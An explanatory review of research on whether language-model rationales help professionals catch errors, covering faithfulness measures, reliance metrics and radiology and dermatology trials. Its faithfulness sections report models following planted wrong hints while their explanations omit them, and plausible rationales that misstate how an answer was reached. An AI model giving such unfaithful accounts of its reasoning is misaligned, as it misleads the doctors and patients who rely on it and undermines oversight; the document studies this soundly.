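# Plausible rationales from language models in medical, legal and audit work: error detection, responsibility and safeguards

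## What a rationale is, and how checking is measured

Doctors, lawyers and auditors now use language models, which are computer programs that generate text, to suggest diagnoses, research points of law and review accounts. A model usually gives written reasons for its answer, called a rationale, as a chain of steps, a summary or a list of cited sources. The rationale can sound plausible even when the answer is wrong. Experiments have tested whether a rationale helps readers catch the error or makes them more likely to accept it, and courts have begun to deal with errors that nobody caught.

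In one example from a Russian collection of medical records, a patient complained that a blood-pressure cuff had been leaving bruises for three days. The readings ran from 113 to 140 over 66 to 82, and the recorded diagnosis was hypertensive heart disease, which is heart damage from long-standing high blood pressure. Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to explain why the complaint fitted the diagnosis. The model's tidy explanation was that high blood pressure damages the vessels, strains the heart muscle and so leads to bruises. Two of the three doctors who read it objected that high blood pressure does not cause bruising under the skin. One added that this patient's pressure was normal and that the bruises suggested another condition, perhaps a shortage of platelets.

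In the study, doctors assessed an explanation only after accepting the diagnosis as a valid hypothesis, so both doctors who objected had already accepted the diagnosis. In a clinic, they would next have signed the record or sent it back.

### Correct, plausible, faithful

An answer is correct when it fits the facts of the case. A rationale is plausible when it convinces its reader, whether or not it is true, and faithful when it describes what produced the model's answer. This second distinction goes back to Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. According to the summary in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), they argued that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. The bruising paragraph was plausible at a glance, but it could not have been faithful, because the researchers had supplied the diagnosis and asked GPT-3.5 for reasons.

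A model can also give a correct answer with reasons that played no part in producing it, and reading the reasons more carefully will not reveal this. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist can verify what a rationale states but not why the model stated it. To learn that, researchers have to alter something in the input and see whether the answer changes.

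In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each question included an added hint that named a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT-5 chose the wrong option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini Pro 2.5 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases, though the model followed wrong hints about as often as the others did. Most of these explanations would have given a doctor a medical argument for a wrong option without mentioning the hint that led to it. Real files contain similar hints, such as a suspected disease named in a referral letter or a convenient accounting treatment proposed by a finance director.

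The exact rates call for some caution because Afolabi and colleagues searched for acknowledgements with a keyword detector, which can miss subtle ones, and used blunter hints than most that a professional would meet. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also cites other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintains that any notable amount of it is dangerous. The measured rate also depends on which text is checked. Reasoning models write out working before they answer, and a professional often sees only the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the working often acknowledged a hint that the answer left out. For DeepSeek-R1, one of the two most consistent models in that study, a keyword count found acknowledgements in 95.5% of the working texts and 72.5% of the answers.

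*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tests rationales by deleting the stated reasons one at a time. Six models answered 150 medical examination questions and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), which the researchers take as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and add the medical language afterwards. But at least part of that gap may arise because easy questions often contain several clues, each sufficient alone, so deleting one leaves the answer unchanged even if the model used them all. The easiest questions in the study did show the lowest shares. The test measures whether deleting a stated reason changes the answer, which does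 not establish how the model reached it.

Even on the cautious reading, a rationale that reads well is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful rationale can look sound even when the answer is bad, whereas a faithful one should show a flaw somewhere.

### What reasons are supposed to do

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes two hopes people have for models that explain their advice. If the advice is wrong, the explanation may contain something the reader knows to be false, so the reader can keep a better answer. If the reader is wrong, a good explanation may teach them something. In the paper's example, a child mistakes a very small dog for a rat. The system labels the animal a dog and highlights the part of the picture that led to the label, and the child learns that dogs can be that small.

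People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and follow the advice more readily, whatever its quality. Earlier experiments give this some support. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises them as showing that readers of long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 online participants a fact-checking task with the source documents one click away. Participants used the documents less often when a written explanation was on the screen. They did turn to the documents when an explanation seemed thin or flawed, but this is reassuring only where the flaws are visible in the explanation itself.

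Rationales can teach some readers and mislead others, or teach and mislead the same reader on different cases. A measure that combines these results will not show both effects.

### Measuring whether people check

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs, while overreliance means following model advice that is wrong. The terms overlap, but either can occur without the other. A lawyer who files a correct memo without reading it shows automation bias but not overreliance. If the lawyer instead studies a wrong memo for an hour and is persuaded by it, that is overreliance despite the effort. Persuasive rationales make the second case a concern, because telling people to read more carefully may not prevent it.

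Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as a common definition and reports that explanations had rarely produced it by then. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares frameworks that use different labels for a person's switch from a wrong initial answer to correct advice: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance".

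Counting how often people agree with right and wrong advice is a flawed way to measure whether they can tell the two apart, because a doctor and a model may reach the same diagnosis independently. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each participant answer, see the advice, then answer again. They exclude every case in which the first answer already matched the advice, and compute two ratios from the rest.

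Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the model right:

**RAIR = cases where the person switched to the model's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the model right**

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the model wrong:

**RSR = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the model wrong**

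Each ratio runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better for both. They have to be read together because someone who ignores all advice has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, while someone who always follows it has the reverse. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of dermatologists shown cited sources, therefore describes automation bias as a high RAIR with an RSR close to 0.

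An invented example shows why the ratios are useful. An auditor reviews 100 items and would get 70 right alone, while the model gets 80 right. Both are right on 60 items and both are wrong on 10. Only the model is right on 20, and only the auditor is right on the remaining 10. Suppose the auditor never changes an answer that the model shares, and never reaches a right answer when both started out wrong. The auditor reviews the items twice, first with only the model's answers and then, with no memory of the first round, with both answers and rationales.

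| | Answers only | Answers with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| RAIR | 40% | 80% |
| Kept own right answer against the model (of 10) | 9 | 4 |
| RSR | 90% | 40% |
| Final answers correct (of 100) | 77 | 80 |

With rationales, the auditor gains 20 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 8 items and loses 10 × (0.90 − 0.40) = 5, so average accuracy rises by three points. Someone summarizing the trial might report that rationales help, but the auditor now gives up six correct answers instead of one.

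Whether rationales raise or lower accuracy depends on the caseload. Suppose the two groups are swapped, so that the auditor is right and the model wrong on 20 items and the opposite holds on 10. With the same RAIR and RSR as before, the auditor now gets 82 items correct with bare answers and 76 with rationales. The auditor responds to rationales as before, but the model is wrong more often, so a gain of three points becomes a loss of six. The average accuracy reported in a trial therefore depends partly on how many model errors its designers included.

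A milder version of the invented case appears in real data. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain did not come from catching more errors, since participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

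Explanations can also work better than feared. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 online participants to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Highlighting the words that drove the system's verdict raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result of borderline statistical significance. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. The explanations were highlighted words, not sentences, and the participants had no professional stake in the outcome, so the result applies only loosely to doctors or auditors.

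RSR is often calculated from very few cases, because a good model is seldom wrong when the person is right. In the invented audit there are ten such cases, so one changed answer moves RSR by ten percentage points. Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that half the advice was wrong, which makes the measure more stable but exposes people to far more errors than a working system would. Both ratios also require the person to answer before seeing the model's advice, and many professionals read the model's draft before forming a view. Perhaps partly for these reasons, the ratios are far from universal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, found RAIR in ten studies and RSR in nine, while thirteen measured overreliance separately.

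### Who answers for the answer

The wrong answers that replaced the auditor's six correct ones would go out under the auditor's name. Research on advice-taking assigns responsibility in the same way. In the terminology that Schemmer and colleagues adopt, the "judge" is the person responsible for the final decision, and the adviser is only a source of advice. Professional signatures work in much the same way. A patient, a court or an investor relies on a document because a qualified person, who had the power to reject what the model wrote, vouches for it. The model has no licence to suspend. An employer or a software company may share the blame for an error, but the signer remains responsible. A persuasive rationale may explain how a careful person missed something, but the signer still has a duty to check, and the rationale adds more text to check.

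### The early evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations make such review possible, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes, which are written cases standing in for patients, about people with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. The model predictions came from either a standard model or models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia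 as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map over the chest X-ray, marking the areas that had influenced the prediction.

Without any model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points alone and by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points alone and by 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps for the age-biased model highlighted bone density, well outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. With the biased models, the 2.3-point difference between having heat maps and not having them was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the study does not rule out a modest protective effect, but the maps did not come close to undoing the harm. The study also tested only images, which clinicians must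 interpret before they can treat them as reasons. Written rationales are easier to follow, which might make them either more or less protective than heat maps.

Umerenkov and colleagues, whose records included the bruised patient, did test explanations written in sentences. Three doctors judged whether each diagnosis was a valid hypothesis, first with a GPT-3.5 explanation and later, for 470-odd of the same pairs of complaint and diagnosis, without one. They agreed with 426, 397 and 455 diagnoses with explanations, and 399, 378 and 414 without them. Some changes were to be expected, since the doctors repeated their verdict only 93% to 98% of the time when they saw the same diagnosis again after more than a month. But random changes should go about equally in both directions, and the doctors accepted 38, 39 and 48 diagnoses only with an explanation, compared with 11, 17 and 7 only without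 one.

This shows that the explanations were persuasive, but not whether persuading the doctors did harm. The researchers had no independent check on which diagnoses were right, and every doctor saw the explained version first. The errors in the explanations are more worrying. One of the researchers, who had medical training, reviewed 40 explanations that at least two doctors had marked as faulty and found that 24 included symptoms the patient had never reported. The doctors had noted this in their comments on 12 of the 24. They had paid more attention to whether a symptom fitted the disease than to whether the patient had it. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite this study when they argue for evaluating persuasiveness and clinical correctness separately.

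Neither experiment had people commit to an answer and then revise it after seeing a language model's reasons. Later trials, covered in the following sections, have done more of this. One of them varied how much reasoning radiologists saw with a diagnosis.

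## Radiologists given a diagnosis alone, a list, or step-by-step reasoning

A language model can give a diagnosis with a few lines of support, a ranked set of alternatives or a long argument, and readers may spot mistakes more easily in one format than in another. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* with 101 radiologists in the United States, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients, making 2,020 assessments in all. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without a model or to see one of three kinds of advice from OpenAI's GPT-4.

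For the "standard output", the researchers simply told GPT-4 to diagnose the patient. For the differential diagnosis, they asked for a ranked list of the five most likely conditions, with a short reason for each. For the chain-of-thought explanation, they asked for one diagnosis explained step by step. They left GPT-4's errors uncorrected.

The vignettes came from the Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists had to type a diagnosis, as they would at work, instead of choosing from a list, and a partly right answer counted as wrong. Some of the control group looked things up on the internet, but none reported using a language model.

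One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed an eye mass that explained the pain and more masses in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The standard output was metastatic cancer, probably from the eye and possibly a melanoma. The diagnosis in the chain-of-thought explanation was metastatic melanoma of the eye. The list of five diagnoses had metastatic carcinoma first, with a note that the eye mass might itself have spread from elsewhere, and did not include melanoma.

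Even the chain-of-thought explanation, which had the right diagnosis, contained a questionable step headed "Pathological Confirmation". The vignette contains no pathology result and mentions only that surgeons removed the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue.

The standard output also contained reasons. It averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the chain-of-thought explanations and 209 for the lists. Spitzer and colleagues describe it as a diagnosis with no explanation or a brief one that mostly repeats the case. For the woman with the eye tumour, it gave three sentences linking the masses to the diagnosis. The experiment therefore compares short reasons with long ones and cannot show how a diagnosis without reasons would have affected the radiologists.

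### Accuracy with each format

Radiologists given chain-of-thought explanations were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the control group, 7.2 above the standard-output group and 9.7 above the list group. The table also gives the share of cases in which radiologists "followed" GPT-4, meaning that their diagnosis matched GPT-4's or, in the list group, the first diagnosis on its list.

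| | Standard output | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (24 more had no model) | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no model | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with right reasons | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with wrong reasons | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
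| Followed a wrong diagnosis with right reasons | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with wrong reasons | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Chance could easily explain the small gains from the standard output and the list over the control group. The evidence for a chain-of-thought gain over the control group is much stronger (P = 0.001). The chain-of-thought gain over the standard output is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 14.2 points. Different people saw each format, so a few unusually good radiologists in one group could move the result, as the researchers acknowledge. Of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish, which would bias the comparison if one format led more hurried readers to quit than another.

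The pattern held among specialists reading cases in their own field. Compared with the control group, they gained 13.0 points with chain-of-thought explanations and a statistically insignificant 3.7 points with the list. The radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so a hospital that used such ratings to choose a format would have learned little about which one improved its doctors' diagnoses.

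### Why the list did badly

When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own in 63.3% of cases if the accompanying reasons were right and in 80.0% if the reasons were also wrong. When given a diagnosis alone or step-by-step reasoning, they repeated a wrong diagnosis less than a third of the time.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses feels complete. They draw on research by Baruch Fischhoff and others into fault trees, branching diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. The more branches a diagram shows, the less people think about the ones that are missing. A radiologist who reads five named conditions may stop looking for a sixth, whereas an argument for a single diagnosis leaves the alternatives open.

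An illusion of completeness explains some of the errors better than others. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. In four of them, the right diagnosis was missing from the list, and the illusion could explain why radiologists failed to think of it. In the other three, it was second on the list, so a reader who treated the list as complete could still have chosen it. But most answers across the seven cases repeated the first item, so the ranking itself seems to have influenced the radiologists.

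The researchers also write that the list lacked explicit reasoning for each condition, but their own example seems to contradict this. In the eye case, GPT-4 labeled the first diagnosis "Best Fit" and gave supporting evidence for it, then explained why each of the other four was less likely. If GPT-4 wrote the other lists in the same way, radiologists read a reason to reject the right diagnosis in the three cases where it came second.

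Differences in the errors may also explain part of the gap between the formats. GPT-4 made seven errors in the top diagnoses of its lists, five errors in its standard outputs and four errors in its chain-of-thought explanations, so the groups saw different sets of wrong answers. A near miss, such as carcinoma for melanoma, is easier to accept than a diagnosis involving the wrong organ. Some radiologists might have made the same near miss without any model, and the measure would still count them as following the model.

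Lists do better in studies that set a different task. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), 20 clinicians listed possible diagnoses for 302 difficult cases, whereas Spitzer and colleagues made radiologists commit to one diagnosis. Clinicians with a model's help produced more comprehensive lists than those with only search engines and standard medical resources. Experience may matter too. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports that model-written lists helped beginners more than experts. The researchers expected little benefit in routine cases where a radiologist quickly reaches a confident diagnosis.

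### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors" in the model's output. LMU Munich, where several of the researchers work, goes a little further in its press release *Medical diagnoses* (2026). It says step-by-step explanations make doctors more likely to recognise errors, and warns that short answers and lists without explanation can lead to misplaced confidence.

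The figures support this claim when chain-of-thought explanations are compared with the list, but not with the standard output. When both diagnosis and reasons were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with chain-of-thought explanations and 30.6% with the standard output. The samples are small. The four wrong chain-of-thought diagnoses, each read by 23 radiologists, produced 92 answers, 28 of which repeated the error. Adding the cases in which the standard output gave a wrong diagnosis but sound reasons lowers its rate slightly. The published percentages fit 34 repeated errors in 120 answers, or 28.3%. A two-point difference on so few cases is not meaningful, but the figures give no sign that the extra 126 words of reasoning helped radiologists reject a wrong diagnosis.

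Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4 also often failed to reach the right one. According to the paper, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the chain-of-thought group must have scored below GPT-4's 80%. This group followed right diagnoses at least 90.8% of the time, so the 16 cases with right advice contributed at least 72.6 percentage points to its score. The four cases with wrong advice therefore contributed fewer than 7.4 of a possible 20 points, so the radiologists reached the right diagnosis in fewer than 37% of them. Since they repeated GPT-4's error in about 30%, roughly a third or more of their answers in these four cases must have been other diagnoses that the researchers marked as wrong.

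Radiologists who used the reasoning to check the diagnosis should also have become more doubtful when the reasoning was flawed. This may have happened with the standard output, where they followed correct diagnoses 90.1% of the time when the reasons were sound and 81.2% when they were flawed. With chain-of-thought explanations, the rates were 90.8% when the reasons were sound and 94.0% when they were flawed. Spitzer and colleagues observe that the correctness of an explanation had limited influence on whether radiologists followed the advice.

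The 94.0% may include answers from radiologists who already knew that the patient had a brain metastasis, noticed a silly sentence in the explanation, ignored it and typed the right answer. The experiment cannot separate these radiologists from those who believed every word, because no radiologist recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice. The missing diagnoses also make it impossible to calculate RAIR or RSR, although the paper explains its results in terms of appropriate reliance and shares an author, Niklas Kühl, with the study that defined both ratios.

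Most of the advantage of chain-of-thought explanations over the short answer must therefore have come from cases where GPT-4 was right. Radiologists who saw these explanations were somewhat more likely to accept correct diagnoses, and more of the diagnoses they saw were correct.

### A better explanation or a better answer?

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changes the text the radiologist reads and can also change the diagnosis. The chain-of-thought prompt produced 16 correct diagnoses out of 20, while the standard prompt produced 15. Any comparison between the two groups therefore mixes the effect of the longer explanation with the effect of the extra correct diagnosis.

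A rough calculation shows how much the extra answer could matter. One case in 20 is worth five percentage points of a radiologist's score. Changing the advice on that case from wrong to right helps only those who would otherwise have missed it:

**gain = 5 points × (share of radiologists correct when the advice is right − share correct when it is wrong)**

Radiologists were correct about 90% of the time when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the chain-of-thought group was correct between zero and 37% of the time, by the reasoning above, and the standard-output group may have been similar. One extra right answer from GPT-4 would then add between 5 × (0.90 − 0.37) = 2.7 points and 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 points, so it could account for between a third and two thirds of the 7.2-point lead. Chance could easily produce the remaining 2.7 to 4.5 points with groups of 23 and 24 people. The calculation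 is crude, since the two prompts may have led to different diagnoses on several cases, with a net difference of one right answer.

The researchers anticipated this objection and used a regression to control for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The chain-of-thought group still did better. Its coefficient converts to odds of a correct diagnosis about 1.7 times those of the standard-output group (P = 0.016) and 2.8 times those of the list group. This is the paper's best evidence that the format itself had an effect, but 20 cases are few for separating that effect from the effect of a correct answer. The radiologists may also have been right more often simply because they accepted good advice more often, so the result does not support the claim about catching errors.

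A second check kept only the cases in which the correctness of both diagnosis and explanation was the same in all three formats. On these cases, the control group scored 77.60%, the standard-output group 89.58%, the chain-of-thought group 94.02% and the list group 95.83%. Chain-of-thought explanations no longer had a significant advantage, and the list group, which had done badly overall, scored slightly higher. Spitzer and colleagues argue that this restriction removes the cases in which a model's support makes the most difference.

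They have a point, and the check was apparently narrow. All four percentages are consistent with exactly eight cases, such as 149 right answers out of 192 in the control group and 230 out of 240 in the list group. GPT-4's advice was almost certainly right in all eight, since scores reached 94% and 96%. The check therefore provides no evidence about errors in either direction, but it suggests that a list is harmless when its first diagnosis is right. This agrees with the researchers' view that lists may become more useful as models grow more accurate.

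In two further analyses, the lead of step-by-step reasoning over the standard output was smaller but did not disappear. It shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5 after adjustment for the length of the advice and of the radiologists' answers, and for the time they took. This adjustment may be too strict, because length is part of what distinguishes a step-by-step explanation from a short answer. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the paper reports a lead of 7.0 points, which just misses the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.081). It also reports the same figures for a comparison with the control group, so one of the two descriptions is probably a mistake.

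It is also doubtful that the chain-of-thought prompt made GPT-4 a better diagnostician in general. The rise from 75% to 80% amounts to one case, and the researchers' own test of the difference gives P = 0.705, yet they treat it as support for careful prompting. They also ran GPT-4 with a setting that lets the same prompt produce different answers, so a second run might have erased or doubled the gap. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability in medicine* reports that GPT-4 was about equally accurate whichever style of step-by-step reasoning the prompt requested, though the older GPT-3.5 did worse when told to reason by differential diagnosis. One explanation it offers is that GPT-4 reached its diagnosis in some other way and then wrote it up in the requested style. If that also happened in the radiology study, the radiologists read plausible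 steps that did not show how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis.

Prompts can change a model's answers in other circumstances. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which misleading but clinically plausible wording harmed performance most on questions that combined text and images, the kind of case that Spitzer and colleagues used. A clean test of explanation formats would hold the diagnosis constant and attach different reasons to it.

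### Good reasons for bad diagnoses

A team led by Jiyoung Song at Seoul National University Hospital studied the quality of reasons rather than their format. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with advice from one of two OpenAI models. GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, which worked from the images, was right in 27%.

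Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but also more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour, a growth arising from the lining of the lung. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumour, with a rationale that scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, a man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a fungal infection. Three of the five readers started with the wrong diagnosis, and all five had the right one after reading a rationale that scored five out of five.

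Readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. However, the researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random. A model may write its best rationales for wrong diagnoses that are close to the truth, and those diagnoses would tempt readers anyway. Still, the result casts some doubt on the hope that more convincing reasoning will expose a model's mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues found that readers accepted errors about as often with longer reasons as with the short answer, while Song's team found that readers accepted more errors when the reasons were better.

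Visual explanations may affect radiologists differently from written ones. In a study led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI system's recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision, they followed the altered recommendations in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them. This benefit is far larger than the one Jabbour and colleagues found for heat maps on chest X-rays.

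The study design may have made the maps look more helpful than they are. The radiologists appear to have always used them in the last round, after reading the same images twice before, although the rounds were at least a month apart. The researchers had also altered the recommendation, while the map presumably still showed what the system had picked out in the image, so the two could visibly conflict. A chain-of-thought explanation rarely gives a reader such a clue, because the model writes the reasons to fit the diagnosis. In the radiology experiment, none of the wrong chain-of-thought diagnoses came with a correct explanation.

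GPT-4 is now an old model. The paper dates the experiment to late 2025, but the preprint, *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions in Radiology*, reported the same sample and results in March 2025, so the work was probably done earlier. Newer models still have this problem. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases, in which many gave wrong findings with full confidence. The best format may also depend on the reader, since an experiment with family doctors judging skin conditions found the opposite ranking.

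## Family doctors and lay people judging skin conditions

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested advice based on an image classifier they had trained. The classifier supplied one diagnosis for each photograph, whatever the format of the advice, and some participants saw that diagnosis without reasons. The radiology trial, by contrast, compared only long reasons with short ones, and GPT-4's diagnosis could change with the format. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the dermatology paper in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for the experiment.

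The researchers asked 623 lay participants to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students had the harder task of typing their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The conditions in these photographs ranged from eczema to a rare lymphoma of the skin.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of advice and one of two orders of work. One kind of advice gave only the classifier's diagnosis and confidence. The other three added a heat map, a set of similar photographs with the same label, or a short written explanation. In the human-first order, participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. In the AI-first order, they answered with the advice in view, then reconsidered with it hidden. Lay participants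 always received ten right diagnoses and two wrong ones, while physicians received an average of 9.5 right and 2.5 wrong.

The classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4V a photograph and the classifier's label and told it to explain the label, giving only the criteria it was certain of. Its explanations could not be a faithful account of the classifier's reasoning, because it had no access to that reasoning. The heat maps and similar photographs did come from the classifier's own calculations. The prompt also did not allow GPT-4V to object when a label did not fit the photograph, and the researchers accept that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

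### Lay people

The table shows, in percentage points, how much each kind of advice changed participants' accuracy compared with their unaided answers. A physician's answer counts as accurate if the first of the three diagnoses was right.

| | Diagnosis only | Heat map | Similar photographs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, all photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |
| Lay people, classifier right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
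| Lay people, classifier wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| Physicians, all photographs | +25.8 | +21.6 | +21.0 | +17.7 |

Lay participants were 69.7% accurate alone and 75.8% accurate with advice. Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The advice mainly helped people avoid mistaking moles for cancer and did little to help them find cancers.

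Written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither difference is statistically significant alone (P = 0.183 and P = 0.108), but together they widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice by 11.3 points, which is significant (P = 0.032). There is reasonable evidence that the explanations made people depend more on the classifier, and weaker evidence about the size of the gain or the loss.

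As in the invented audit, the net effect depends on how often the advice is right. If *p* is the share of right diagnoses, then:

**effect of adding a written explanation = 4.8 × p − 6.5 × (1 − p)**

In the experiment, *p* was 10/12 and the explanations added 2.9 points overall. The effect would fall to zero with a classifier that was right about 58% of the time, assuming people reacted to it in the same way. Even when the explanations help on average, they would mostly worsen judgments for someone with an unusual mole of the kind that the classifier often gets wrong.

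One photograph showed a dysplastic naevus, a mole that looks irregular but is not cancer. The classifier called it melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half" and similar points about colour and border. Xu and colleagues say that such explanations rarely contained invented signs and more often cited a real criterion for melanoma that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. A reader who checked the explanation against the picture would have found an uneven mole, as described, and would have needed to know how uneven a harmless mole can be to spot the error.

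The study's tutorial may have made this worse. Before starting, lay participants learned the ABCDE rule, a melanoma checklist that begins with asymmetry, border and colour, and GPT-4V was prompted to follow the same rule. Its explanations therefore used criteria participants had just learned, which would tend to make a wrong diagnosis look well supported. People who had never heard of the rule might have found the explanations less convincing, or might have had even less knowledge to judge them by.

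Poor explanations also persuaded people. Three dermatologists rated the heat maps, similar photographs and written explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis, though their agreement was only fair to moderate. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, this persuasion helped, and lay people gained roughly 9 to 12 points more from written explanations than from heat maps or similar photographs. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT account of the published study, adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the classifier was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy.

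### Primary care physicians

The ranking was reversed for physicians, with the diagnosis alone helping most and the written explanation least. Their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without advice, and advice raised this by 21.5 points on average. The 8.1-point difference between the diagnosis alone and the explanation has a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points in favour of the diagnosis to 4.4 in favour of the explanation, so the study does not establish that written explanations help physicians less. It therefore does not really contradict the radiology trial.

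The shortfall, if real, came from the cases where the classifier was right. In those cases, physicians with written explanations gained 10.0 points less than those with only a diagnosis (P = 0.105). When the classifier was wrong, the physicians with explanations did 2.8 points better (P = 0.649). Taken at face value, these differences would mean that the explanations made physicians reject good advice more often without helping them much against bad advice, but chance could account for both differences.

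Wrong diagnoses barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format; the largest change was about two points, and none was significant. Written explanations also improved the correlation between confidence and accuracy, from 0.08 without any advice to 0.49, and the improvement held when the classifier was wrong. The correlation appears to be across physicians. If so, more accurate physicians were also more confident, but this does not show that an individual physician could tell which answers to doubt. Average confidence rose more with written explanations (3.5 points) than with any other format, even though accuracy rose least.

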